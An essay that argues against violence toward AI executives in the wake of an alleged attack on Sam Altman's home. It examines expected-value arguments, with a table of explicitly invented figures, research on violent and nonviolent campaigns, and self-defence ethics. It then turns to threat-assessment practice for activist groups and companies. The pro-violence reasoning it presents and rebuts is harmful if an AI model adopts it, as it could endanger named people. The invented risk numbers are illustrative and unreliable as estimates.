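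One reader replied that those agreements came only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. That is a reasonable worry, because governments may not act on AI until something terrible has happened. But the possibility that a campaign will be too slow doesn't mean it has already failed.

A supporter of violence could accept this and argue that violence has better odds. Arridge's view allows for this argument because he rejects the strict rule that a defender must use the least harmful means that would work. He thinks a defender may also consider how likely each option is to succeed. If killing an attacker gives the victim a 90 percent chance of survival and breaking the attacker's arm gives a 10 percent chance, killing seems necessary. It might not be if breaking the arm gave a 70 percent chance. On this approach, the case for violence depends almost entirely on how much, if at all, it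 would lower the risk of extinction.

### The expected-value calculation

Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive, so each 0.01 percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

Suppose somebody believes that killing one executive would delay dangerous AI and cut the chance of extinction from 20 percent to 19.99 percent. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save an expected 800,000 lives. A benefit a thousand times smaller would still save 800. The calculation would favor the killing for almost any assumed benefit, so it adds no support beyond the assumption that the killing would reduce the risk, and nobody has any evidence for that assumption.

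The table adds some other effects an attack could have. All the numbers are invented and show only how easily the answer changes.

| Effect added | Change in extinction risk, in percentage points | Running total | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, if nobody replaced the executive | −0.010 | −0.010 | 800,000 fewer |
| A successor recovers nine-tenths of the delay | +0.009 | −0.001 | 80,000 fewer |
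| Public backlash makes a treaty less likely | +0.005 | +0.004 | 320,000 more |
| Governments and companies cooperate less on safety | +0.002 | +0.006 | 480,000 more |
| Tighter secrecy hides dangerous systems | +0.001 | +0.007 | 560,000 more |

The backlash figure assumes that a treaty would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that the attack lowers the chance of a treaty by one in 2,000. If a successor takes over, the attack does more harm than good when it lowers that chance by more than one in 10,000, a fifth of the assumed reduction. Even if nobody replaced the executive, a reduction of one in 1,000 would cancel the benefit.

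If an AI developer or company were attacked, others would probably take its place. Yudkowsky argues that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning about extinction, so he has no obvious motive to understate what an attack could achieve.

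The other effects are harder to establish. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that China's government would refuse to deal with any movement linked to violence, and that companies would cancel outside audits for security reasons and treat worried employees as possible threats. These predictions are reasonable, but the essay lists only harms. Its author admitted leaving out the best case for violence for fear that people would take it out of context. Readers objected that attackers might damage equipment instead of hurting people, and that the public might distinguish a violent faction from the rest of the movement. Attacking equipment would avoid the problem that staff can be replaced, but companies would rebuild, competitors would carry on, and the attack could still provoke backlash and secrecy.

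Somebody who favours violence could instead assume that the attack would draw attention to the danger and raise the chance of a treaty by one in 2,000. The table would then show 240,000 fewer expected deaths. No one can measure a change that small in either direction, so the calculation cannot justify killing anyone. Lawful campaigns can backfire too, but they don't involve killing people.

The months after the attack on Sam Altman's home do not settle whether such violence works. Altman was still running OpenAI in September, which supports the prediction that an attack like this would not slow the company. By then he had spoken in favour of pacing AI development, and an admirer of the attack might credit it for that. But the employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* had appeared in the meantime, and nothing published connects his statement with the attack.

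### Research on whether violence works

The best-known study is *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. They think this is mainly because far more people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, and large numbers make it easier to win over officials, soldiers and businesses.

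The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of non-violence. People may take up arms mainly where the government is most brutal, and campaigns there would often fail whatever methods they used. Many campaigns counted as non-violent also included riots or had armed groups fighting for the same cause.

Chenoweth and Stephan's study is also a poor match for a campaign about AI because it covers attempts to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. People who fear extinction mostly want a law or a treaty, and a lone attacker has no mass movement whose size could affect the outcome. ACOUP's *Against the State* (2026), a historian's introduction to insurgency and protest, stresses that local conditions heavily shape such movements, especially the kind of state they oppose and the sympathies of its people. In a democracy with working courts and police, violence probably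 does worse than the study's figures imply, but the study does not test this.

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as terrorist organisations and found that they achieved only 7 percent of their 42 policy aims. The sample is small, and groups that had won might have been removed from the list. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that attacking civilians will change policy.

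One reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, as a counterexample because some former members later held respected university posts. Those careers don't show that the bombings achieved the group's aims.

A better reason to doubt that violence always backfires is that a movement's more extreme faction, its **radical flank**, may help the moderates by making their demands look reasonable. Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside money as Black radicals became more prominent in the 1960s. The donors may have been reacting to the radicals, but they may also have been reacting to the wider civil rights campaign, which was the largest in the country's history.

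Chenoweth and Schock (2015) studied 106 mainly non-violent campaigns and found that armed groups fighting at the same time did not generally help them. Campaigns with such groups alongside them drew fewer participants, and those with low participation were less likely to succeed. The violence may not have caused the low turnout, since armed groups may appear where people are already too frightened to march.

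Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who reads about which protest. Orazani and colleagues combined such experiments in 2021, and a reader summarised their results under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Reading about non-violent protest raised support for the protesters' cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but clear effect. Reading about violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from no effect. These results support peaceful protest but do not confirm Yudkowsky's stronger claim that violent factions lose public sympathy.

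Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in 2022 that people were more supportive of a moderate animal rights or climate group after reading about a radical group that used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. Their two online experiments had 2,772 participants. PauseAI could in theory gain from an attack in the same way, but only if people saw it as separate from the attacker, and some commentators did not make that distinction after the firebombing.

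Another reader objected that experiments of this kind miss intimidation. People who answer a survey about a protest are not afraid of the protesters, but a politician who has had a brick thrown through the window might be. Violence can frighten individuals, as it did the researchers who gave up animal experiments. But frightening a few people is a poor way to get a treaty that binds every country, and no study has tested whether attacks on executives can bring one about.

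### Objections that do not depend on results

Rights make killing harder to justify than counting the expected lives saved would suggest. Someone who has not forfeited the right not to be killed may be killed only to achieve a far greater good. Many philosophers would probably accept killing one innocent person if it were certain to save all of humanity. A guess that the killing has a one in 10,000 chance of saving humanity is very different, because the death would be nearly certain and the benefit almost entirely speculative.

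An attacker's purpose matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common view that using someone as a means is harder to justify than harming them in other ways. On one version of this view, a person who poses a threat may be liable to more harm if it stops the threat than if it uses them as a means. Killing Altman to "lead by example", as Moreno-Gama allegedly put it, would have used his death to send a message. That is much harder to defend than stopping a man who is about to press a button.

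**Defence of others has limits** when the harm is neither imminent nor certain. The law generally allows deadly force only against an attack that is about to happen. In *State v. Norman*, a woman shot her sleeping husband after 25 years of severe abuse, and the court held that the jury should not consider self-defence. According to a student paper for Columbia's Law in Contemporary Society course, the judges said that allowing it would permit killings based on "subjective speculation" about future crimes. Many people find this result cruel. Her evidence of danger was far better than any attacker of an AI executive could have, because her husband had already hurt her many times.

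*Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues that the law should drop the requirement that a threat be imminent. If force is necessary to stop an attack, waiting until the last moment only takes away the victim's chance of survival. This argument fits extinction risk well, because a superintelligence might leave nobody time to react.

Ferzan (2004), in *Defending Imminence*, argues that self-defence is a limited right to respond to aggression, and that imminence separates aggression from a merely potential threat. Without the imminence requirement, she warns, a sufficient need could also have justified the American war against Iraq. The weapons stockpiles that the invaders cited as grounds for that war were never found. *Self-Defense and Imminence* takes a middle position, allowing some force against threats that are not imminent, but as an emergency exception with stricter limits.

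Dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent would do little to justify violence against AI developers. Even *Self-Defense Without Imminence* considers force that is necessary to prevent an attack, and nobody can show that killing an AI executive is necessary or would prevent anything.

**Private judgement is unreliable**, even when the person is sincere. If 1,000 people each consider an attack that would in fact do harm, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of realising this, there is still about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them gets it wrong, and one such error is enough to kill someone. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 forum discussion of Yudkowsky's views, similarly argued that if people who are far more confident of doom than most experts take extreme action whenever they feel sure, they will do things that most experts think are bad.

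Yudkowsky makes his own version of this objection. When people asked whether terrorism would be right if it worked, he referred them to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. It argues that people are so good at inventing noble reasons for harmful acts that they should keep to certain rules even when breaking them seems to do more good.

**Anyone with a strong fear could claim the same permission to use violence.** That would include the roughly 46 million Americans who, according to the polling discussed earlier, think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. It would also include people who think abortion is mass murder or that vaccines are killing children. Some people think stopping AI would be deadly. One reader told Yudkowsky that everyone alive will die within a century without AI, but perhaps not with it. Someone who believes that could use the same reasoning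 to justify attacking the leaders of PauseAI.

Nobody could follow a rule that permits violence only when the attacker's fear is true, because every attacker believes that his own fear is true. A rule that protects executives from mistaken pause advocates therefore has to forbid violence even by those who are correct.

The lack of consent is a weaker objection than it looks. Most people would probably not want anyone to kill an executive on their behalf, and some philosophers think a rescuer may not use force to save people who refuse help. On one version of this view, the rescuer leaves those people out when weighing the benefits. But even if 99 percent of humanity refused, about 80 million people would remain, and saving them would still be an enormous benefit if the attack worked.

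### Private violence and enforcement by states

Critics often say that Yudkowsky called for violence in an article for TIME in March 2023. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most powerful AI models. Governments would shut down the biggest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

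Readers in the forum discussion disagreed sharply about the plan. One called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts the chance of doom below 20 percent, since bombing Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. Another pointed out that striking a country that never signed the treaty is not treaty enforcement. Defenders compared the plan to the ban on biological weapons and noted that Israel had destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a wider war. A critic answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

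In replies collected in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, Yudkowsky agreed that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that his proposal was extraordinary. He denied suggesting nuclear strikes, and said he meant that governments should destroy the data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He had once talked on a podcast about a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons, but later withdrew that remark and apologised.

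His main defence is that lawful force differs from private violence. All law depends on force in the end, because people who defy it can go to jail. But in a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying. Altman could avoid a legal penalty by not building a superintelligence, but no rule would have protected him from a stranger who had privately decided that he deserved a firebomb.

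This distinction is sound, but it doesn't justify every use of state force. Yudkowsky admits that laws can be unjust. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* noted that states can be capricious too, and that the English Parliament had the better claim to be upholding the law when it fought Charles I. The distinction is clearest inside a democracy, where people can argue over a ban before it passes, challenge it in court and vote to repeal it. It is weakest when an alliance bombs a country that rejected the rule, because that country had no vote on it and may have no court to appeal to. The strike could also kill innocent technicians and guards.

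Enforcement could also intrude on ordinary life. Haldar argues in *AI doomers will doom us* that a real ban would require surveillance of all computing and the end of encryption. Yudkowsky answers that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without controlling everyone's daily life, and that they could keep specialised chips in a limited number of supervised data centres. He is probably right as long as dangerous training needs huge numbers of rare chips. If better methods let people do it with ordinary computers, governments would have to lower the cap on computing power, and Haldar's objection would be much stronger.

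Still, unlike a private attack, a treaty could apply to every company at once, so that a competitor could not simply take over the work.

### Replies from defenders of political violence

Some defenders point to movements that used violence and won. Arridge, following Andreas Malm, cites the campaign for women's votes, the fight against apartheid and the American civil rights movement, and says that sabotage or the threat of it helped all three. It may have, but each also had a mass movement, so the effect of sabotage is very hard to separate from everything else. British suffragettes and Black South Africans also had no vote, whereas Americans who fear AI can vote, sue, strike, stand for office and publish what they like.

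The Business Standard's *Violence is sometimes the answer* gives a better argument, based on the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Nobody can know at the start whether non-violence will work, and people who face a brutal state may reasonably doubt it. This is a sound reply to anyone who claims that non-violence always succeeds, and it has force where a government has closed every peaceful route. It doesn't apply to anti-AI campaigners, whose best-known act of civil disobedience led to only a 14-day jail sentence. Nobody can know at the start whether violence will work either, and Beijing crushed the Hong Kong movement anyway.

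Arridge explains how sabotage could reduce harm from climate change. A wrecked pipeline carries no oil, and the fear of further attacks may put off investors. He leaves open whether this works in practice. The argument is plausible for carbon dioxide because each tonne kept out of the air does a little good. Extinction risk is different, because stopping 5 percent of AI research does not make the world 5 percent safer if the rest still leads to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky probably goes too far when he suggests that partial delays are worthless, since researchers could use even a few extra months to work on safety. But an attack would have to gain more time than it lost through backlash.

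Others see an attack as a sign that the attacker takes the danger seriously, and one reader compared it to a hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike showed his sincerity while putting only himself at risk. Someone who firebombs a house also shows conviction, but the public may conclude only that he is dangerous.

The hardest reply to answer is that resistance can be right even when it is hopeless. Oxford Political Review's *The Success Condition for Protests* (2020) questions whether resistance must be likely to succeed to be permissible. Philosophers discuss a man who is surrounded by killers and has a few bullets left. Shooting one or two of them will not save him, yet many people think he may do it. Some say this is because he is defending his honour, and others say he is protesting against the wrong done to him. Flanigan, in *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, argues that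 the ethics of self-defence permits less political violence than its supporters claim, but that violent protest can sometimes be a fitting response to severe mistreatment.

Even this does not excuse an attack on an AI executive. The surrounded man knows who is trying to kill him, has no other way to respond, and does not put anyone else in greater danger by shooting back. An attacker who fears extinction is guessing about a future harm, could still protest peacefully, and might ruin the chances of a treaty that would have saved everyone.

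## What should AI safety groups do when someone near them turns towards violence?

A group that hears someone talk about violence should find out what they mean, save what they wrote, and call the police at the first sign of a real plan. It may also need to ban them, but a ban won't keep them away from a target. PauseAI's contact with Daniel Moreno-Gama shows how difficult these judgements are. Its moderators responded to something they noticed, but they saw no sign that he might attack anyone.

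### What PauseAI's moderators could have known

Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. Moderators found one of them ambiguous and gave him a warning "out of caution", according to PauseAI. They banned him only after the attack. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Discord also banned him, for "off-platform behavior". He was already in custody, so neither ban protected anyone. After PauseAI's ban, a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped once PauseAI realised that investigators might want them.

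PauseAI did not identify the ambiguous message in its statement. It could be the post of 3 December 2025 in which he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Campaigners often talk this way, and PauseAI itself tells its volunteers, "We need to act", though in hindsight the post looks like a warning sign. eWeek reported that his alias on the server was "Butlerian Jihadist" and that he called the path of AI development "a race to the grave". A moderator could reasonably have taken the alias for a joke about *Dune* and the phrase for ordinary pessimism.

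Other people had more information. According to Stop AI's account, which Goldman quotes, he asked on the group's forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, received a firm "yes" and stopped posting.

| When | What he did | Who could see it | What a better procedure might have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Joined PauseAI's server | PauseAI's moderators | Nothing |
| Date not published | Posted the ambiguous message | PauseAI's moderators | A private conversation and a written note |
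| 3 December 2025 | Wrote that it was "time to actually act" | Anyone on the server | A check for earlier warnings |
| By January 2026 | Asked Stop AI whether talk of violence would get him banned | Stop AI's members and a podcast team | A private question about why he was asking |
| By January 2026 | Wrote about "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs" | The podcast team | Advice from a threat specialist |
| From February 2026 | Saw a psychiatrist, according to his lawyer | His family and doctor | A call from somebody who had read his posts |
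| 10 April 2026 | Allegedly attacked Altman's home | Police, then the public | Copies of his messages, saved before the ban |

When a podcast reporter asked him privately what he meant, he answered, so he might well have answered a moderator too. Stop AI stated its rule correctly, but the exchange ended there, and somebody should have started a longer conversation with him.

The two groups could also have shared what they knew about him. He used almost the same username on both servers, so a moderator could easily have recognised him. But PauseAI US, the movement's separate American organisation, says it has not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Groups that disagree about tactics could still each name one person to take calls about threats. They would have to limit those calls to reports of violent talk, or the arrangement would become a blacklist of awkward members.

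All this would probably have helped only a little. Even if moderators had read every one of these messages, they would have found no named victim, date or weapon, and the police would have had little reason to do more than speak to him. The best chance to intervene was probably in February, when he was reportedly starting treatment. A campaigner could have told his parents then that he had been asking about violence, but only if somebody in one of the groups knew who he was.

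### How often attackers tell someone first

Leakage is when an attacker reveals violent intent to other people before acting. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 64 percent of cases, family or friends knew that the person intended to do something violent, and in 58 percent somebody knew details of the preparations. The attacks were rarely sudden, and many of these people regularly interacted with a wider movement or pressure group, so fellow campaigners may also see the signs.

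Other studies give lower figures. In the FBI's study of 52 lone offenders, someone else knew about the research, planning or preparation in only 25 percent of cases, although bystanders had worried about the offender's behaviour in every case, according to Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'*. The gap may be partly because Gill and colleagues included people who never got as far as an attack, and plotters who talk about their plans are more likely to fail.

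Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States. Of these, 46.5 percent had told someone that they meant to do harm, and more than half of those had spoken only of violence in general. The data would miss any such statements that never became public. Telling someone was much more common among the youngest shooters (18 of the 21 aged 20 or under) and less common when psychosis played a part in the crime (17 of 51). Moreno-Gama was 20 and, according to his lawyer, psychotic. In this study, his age is associated with a higher chance of telling someone, and psychosis with a lower one.

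Two-thirds of the shooters who leaked did so in person and only 13 percent online. Court records show a similar pattern among 31 lone attackers and plotters inspired by Islamic State, who tended to post their support for the cause publicly but to discuss their plans in conversation with people they took for sympathisers. Friends and fellow volunteers are therefore more likely than a forum moderator to hear about a plan.

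All these studies begin with attackers and look back, so moderators cannot learn from them how many harmless people say the same things. Suppose a server has 10,000 members, one of whom will turn violent, and one in a hundred of the others posts something alarming. Moderators who reported every such post would give the police the names of about 100 harmless people for each dangerous one. They should therefore respond to an ambiguous message first with something that does little damage if the person is harmless, such as a private question.

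A careful attacker may also give no useful warning. Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, posted hateful messages online but avoided stating any violent intention. He posted less in the week before the attack and nothing the day before. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a 2026 case study, he revealed his intention only about a minute before he went in. Moreno-Gama also went quiet on Stop AI's forum, but so do many people who join a forum and lose interest.

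### Why people who notice say nothing

In *Obstacles and facilitators to intimate bystanders reporting violent extremism or targeted violence* (2023), researchers asked 123 people in California and Illinois to imagine that someone close to them was planning an attack. Many were afraid of misjudging the danger. They also feared harming the person or losing the relationship, did not know which behaviour was serious enough to report, and doubted that the police would act before a crime. Some feared that the police would hurt the person. Most would have gone to a counsellor or another professional first, but would have called the police if they had to.

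Participants in a Canadian study of 97 people gave similar answers, according to CNA's *Empowering Bystanders to Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026). They said a specific plan would persuade them to report. They wanted to speak to a person and to hear afterwards whether they had done the right thing. Most preferred a confidential report to an anonymous one, because someone could then call them back.

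Both studies asked about hypothetical situations, and people may behave less bravely in real ones. In surveys of the American public, more than three-quarters said they would call the police about someone "talking about planting explosives", but in practice such reports seem to be the exception.

Campaigners may also keep quiet because a report could bring a peaceful movement bad publicity, and members who have been jailed for blockades may not trust the police. A group can remove some of these obstacles by naming one person to call and deciding in advance what that person must pass on. *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, a review of programmes for young people, found that police involvement can make people reluctant to seek help, but that clear criteria for calling the police help staff with hard decisions.

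### What to do, and when

Threat assessment is a structured method for judging whether a person is moving towards violence and for intervening early. Volunteers cannot do a specialist's job, but they can follow the same steps in the same order. If somebody mentions a specific plan, or has both a chosen victim and a weapon, volunteers should go to the police before taking any other step.

Otherwise, the first step is to look for a pattern of behaviour. University of Minnesota's *Warning Behaviors/Indicators*, which draws on FBI guidance, stresses that no single behaviour means a person will become violent. In 2014 Meloy and colleagues compared school shooters with other pupils who had worried their schools. Planning, growing preoccupation, identifying with warriors or earlier attackers, a first act of aggression unrelated to the attack, and a sense that no other option remained were all more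 common among the shooters. Leakage, which means telling others about an intent to attack, was not more common, perhaps because schools often notice worrying pupils through what they say. Preoccupation is a poor guide in a campaign group, where many members may think about AI all day. A member who starts to admire an assassin, or who says that peaceful methods are finished, stands out much more. The most likely mistake is to treat an odd manner, a diagnosis or an intense fear as a sign of danger.

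When a message worries moderators enough to warn its author, they should immediately save it with the date, the username and the surrounding conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes reviewers who judge a flagged exchange by its context and the user's behaviour over time, and volunteer moderators can do that only if somebody kept the earlier messages. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* gets much of this right by telling people to write down what they heard in the speaker's own words, send it to a restricted inbox and leave any investigation to others. But it also says moderators will promptly remove content that poses a safeguarding risk, without telling them to copy it first, so evidence could disappear again. The protocol is undated, so PauseAI may have written it before or after the attack. Keeping records is also risky, since a leaked file could ruin the reputation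 of somebody who only made a bad joke.

A private conversation makes sense when it is unclear what the person meant and nobody feels in danger. Somebody the person already likes should have it, and a second member should know about it. PauseAI's advice for hearing a disclosure, which is to ask open questions, listen, and never promise complete secrecy, also applies here. The conversation can falsely reassure people. According to Hometown Stations, the FBI warns that people often confront the person they are worried about and believe that this alone will be enough. Sam Kirchner seemed sorry after the alleged assault, but he disappeared the same week.

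Family or a clinician can help when the person seems ill, desperate or suicidal. Relatives may know whether he has stopped sleeping or bought a gun. A doctor may be unable to discuss a patient but can usually listen to a caller. If possible, the group should ask the person before contacting anyone, because an unexpected call to his parents could end his trust in everyone involved. If the family is part of the trouble, a friend or counsellor is a better choice.

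Groups should tell the police and the possible target when talk of violence becomes specific, when a person who has made threats gets a weapon, or when such a person vanishes. Each FBI field office has a threat management coordinator for such concerns, according to Seldon's *Top 5 Tips from the FBI*. Callers should give the exact words and dates and admit what they do not know. They should also tell the company's security staff, as Stop AI did over Kirchner, because the police may be slow. The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024) notes that bystanders have tried to report future attackers in places that had no organised way to respond, so a caller who hears nothing should call again. A mistaken report can do serious harm, especially if it brings armed officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis, so the caller should mention any illness and say if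 there is no sign of a weapon.

Finally, the group can cut off the person's access to its money, events, membership lists and younger members. After an assault or an attempt to get money for a weapon, it should do this first. The group loses little by doing so, and can restore access if the worry turns out to be mistaken. The other steps are still necessary. The U.S. Secret Service's *What Is a Behavioral Threat Assessment in School* (2025) points out that threat assessment is neither a disciplinary process nor a form of zero tolerance, so a group that has punished somebody still has to decide whether he is dangerous.

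### Expulsion or continued contact

Expelling a violent member protects the people he might hurt first, usually the other members, and shows everyone else that the group enforces its rule against violence. The argument against it is that he loses the only people who share his fear and still tell him not to hurt anyone, and the group no longer knows what he is doing. Peterson and colleagues add that a punitive response to leakage may deepen a crisis and discourage people from speaking up in future.

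No study has tested whether rejecting such people prevents more violence than keeping them in the group. *Scattered Attacks*, an article on lone-actor terrorism, notes that many lone attackers had once taken part in radical movements or had personal ties to them. Some may have become dangerous because their groups rejected them, while others may have left because they were already more extreme than their friends. Either explanation could fit the Mexican bombers who grew more extreme after other radicals disowned them.

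Kirchner was thrown out twice. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman about him and Guido Reichstadter, "I kicked them out." PauseAI kept its promise to act lawfully, which is a good reason for the decision, but it lost any influence over the two men once they had founded Stop AI. Reichstadter went on to blockades and a hunger strike, so being thrown out does not alone make somebody violent.

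Stop AI later expelled Kirchner but stayed in touch with him. According to WIRED, hours before OpenAI locked down its offices, he announced online that he had left the group. Staying in touch did not prevent his disappearance, but without it his former colleagues might have taken weeks to learn that he was gone.

The best policy is probably to suspend the person from the group's events, accounts and chat servers while one or two people he trusts continue to call him. They should agree on what would make them phone the police, and stop meeting him if they become afraid. This suits a small group whose members know one another. It would do little for a stranger using an alias on a public server, where a moderator may have only one chance to ask him a question before he leaves.

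Contact is also hard on volunteers. Some participants in the Canadian study expected to need professional counselling after reporting someone they loved. A campaigner who spends weeks wondering whether a friend will kill somebody deserves counselling too.

### Members who are frightened but not dangerous

Far more members will need support for fear or depression than will threaten anyone. PauseAI's protocol provides some of this support through referrals to crisis lines, a follow-up call and a quiet room at events. It mainly covers people harmed by another participant, but it also lists "signs of distress, fear, or sudden changes in behaviour" as reasons for concern.

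Support works only if people are willing to ask for it. If a volunteer admits to lying awake over extinction and then finds moderators watching his messages, others will learn to hide their fear. Groups could assign different people to support distressed members and to monitor for threats, and publish a rule that whoever handles distress keeps conversations private unless the member talks about seriously hurting himself or somebody else. A member who mentions suicide needs help the same day. In Peterson and colleagues' data, shooters who had been suicidal beforehand were more likely to have leaked their plans, so asking about suicide may also reveal a plan to hurt others. Most suicidal people have no such plan, and nobody should treat them as suspects.

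### Condemnations, pledges and lawful outlets

AI safety groups quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home, though their statements differed in what they admitted. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the same day and urged the police to hold those responsible to account. DWAtV Podcast quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, as writing that no disagreement with Altman or OpenAI could justify it.

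PauseAI also condemned the attack and wished Altman and his family safety. It then disclosed the warning, the interrupted deletion and how many messages the suspect had written. Admitting to the deletion was embarrassing, which makes the rest of the account more believable. The statement also complained, fairly, about commentators who used the attack against the movement, but this made it read partly as a defence of PauseAI.

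Stop AI's statement was less convincing. The group said on X that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, and that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". But five months earlier it had announced that a co-founder had assaulted a member and renounced non-violence. It would have been accurate, and more to the group's credit, to say that its rule had been broken once and that members had responded.

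These statements can help the public tell campaigners from attackers. They may also discourage someone who hopes the movement will admire him. Moreno-Gama may have hoped for that, if he expected others to follow his example. But PauseAI had rejected violence throughout his two years on its server, and he knew Stop AI's rule because he had asked about it. Condemnation probably has the least effect on someone who has already decided the campaigners are too timid.

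Pledges of non-violence have a similar weakness, since an attacker can sign one. PauseAI US requires its volunteers to sign a commitment to non-violence and the law, and it rejects protest signs with images such as blood. Moreno-Gama never became involved enough to have to sign, and Kirchner allegedly renounced non-violence despite Stop AI's own pledge. A pledge is more useful for alerting a group to danger. Kirchner's colleagues could see at once that he had broken the group's central rule. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* goes further by requiring protesters to promise to report threatening behaviour to organisers or the police immediately, which may make it easier for them to report a friend.

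Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that non-violent organising matters because it can "give people something other than violence to do". PauseAI makes the same case for its petitions and protests. The research on lone attackers is a reason for caution, because many of those attackers had been involved with a movement. But those studies covered only people who attacked, so they left out anyone a movement had calmed down.

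An outlet also has to reach the person. Moreno-Gama could read PauseAI's server for two years without attending anything. If a local volunteer had called him in his first month and invited him to a meeting, he might have found the work satisfying, and somebody would have known his name and noticed a change. Calling every newcomer takes a lot of volunteers' time, and some newcomers will prefer to stay anonymous. Volunteers should also tell newcomers how slow the work is, because a young man who joins expecting a treaty within months may decide that lawful methods have failed when there isn't one.

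## How should AI companies protect their staff without treating critics as suspects?

AI companies should investigate people who show signs of preparing violence and keep lawful campaigners, even hostile ones, out of their threat files. This is hard because most people who make threats never act on them, and many attackers never threaten their target. Companies can also read what users type to their chatbots, and between August and November 2026 Anthropic reported at least three users to the authorities.

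### What the companies have done

Anthropic spent $2.75 million protecting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025, more than four times his base salary. The figure comes from the company's stock market filing, as reported in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026). The company spent another $1.29 million protecting his sister Daniela, its president. The spending began before anyone attacked Sam Altman's home, after the board decided in 2025 that both siblings and their families needed more protection. Meta spent about $22.5 million on Mark Zuckerberg's security in the same year, not counting private flights.

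Ellis and colleagues cite an analysis of company filings that found 38.1 percent of technology firms in the S&P 500 share index disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 26.8 percent in 2021. They also quote Liferaft, a firm that scans social media for large companies. It counted seven times as many online threats against AI chiefs and data centres in May 2026 as in late February, though the number fell somewhat in June. Liferaft sells this monitoring, and it counts threats rather than people, so a few users could account for many of them.

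Companies mostly give ordinary employees advice. OpenAI asks them not to wear its logo outside the office, and Anthropic has almost banned branded merchandise and reminds people to hide their badges when they leave, according to World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, which summarises a New York Post report. According to that account, the companies' main worry is spying. In October 2026 the authorities arrested a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The clothing rules are therefore weak evidence of how much violence the companies expect. Axios' *Tech companies worry about becoming targets after the Capitol attack* reported that Facebook gave its staff similar advice after the January 2021 attack, although it had found no credible threat to them.

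Anthropic has also hired for protective intelligence, which means gathering information about possible threats to particular people or sites. Its advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst* came down from a jobs website on 3 April 2026, a week before the attack on Altman's home. The analyst would watch social media and web forums, investigate "persons of concern", brief bodyguards before trips and share information with the police and other companies.

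The advertisement describes the job as countering threats to Anthropic's "people, facilities, operations, and reputation". A journalist or campaigner can badly damage a company's reputation without endangering anybody. The detailed duties are mostly about physical security, so "reputation" may be there out of habit, but an analyst could take it as permission to keep files on critics. Anthropic wanted at least eight years' experience but listed familiarity with privacy law only as something strong candidates "may also have".

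### How threat assessment works

The US Secret Service developed much of the method used in threat assessment. In the 1990s, its researchers Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked or nearly attacked prominent Americans since 1949. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. Their guide, *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (1998), therefore tells investigators to ask whether a person poses a threat, even if he hasn't made one. Nothing published suggests that Daniel Moreno-Gama threatened Altman or OpenAI directly before the attack.

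The FBI's *Making Prevention a Reality* (2017) describes a similar process and recommends a team from several professions, including mental health and law. A case from June 2026 can illustrate the stages. An Oklahoma man who wanted a refund from Anthropic and could not reach a human wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol and then they would talk about his money.

The process starts when the person who reads the message reports it. That person has to know where to send it and should pass on the whole exchange instead of a summary.

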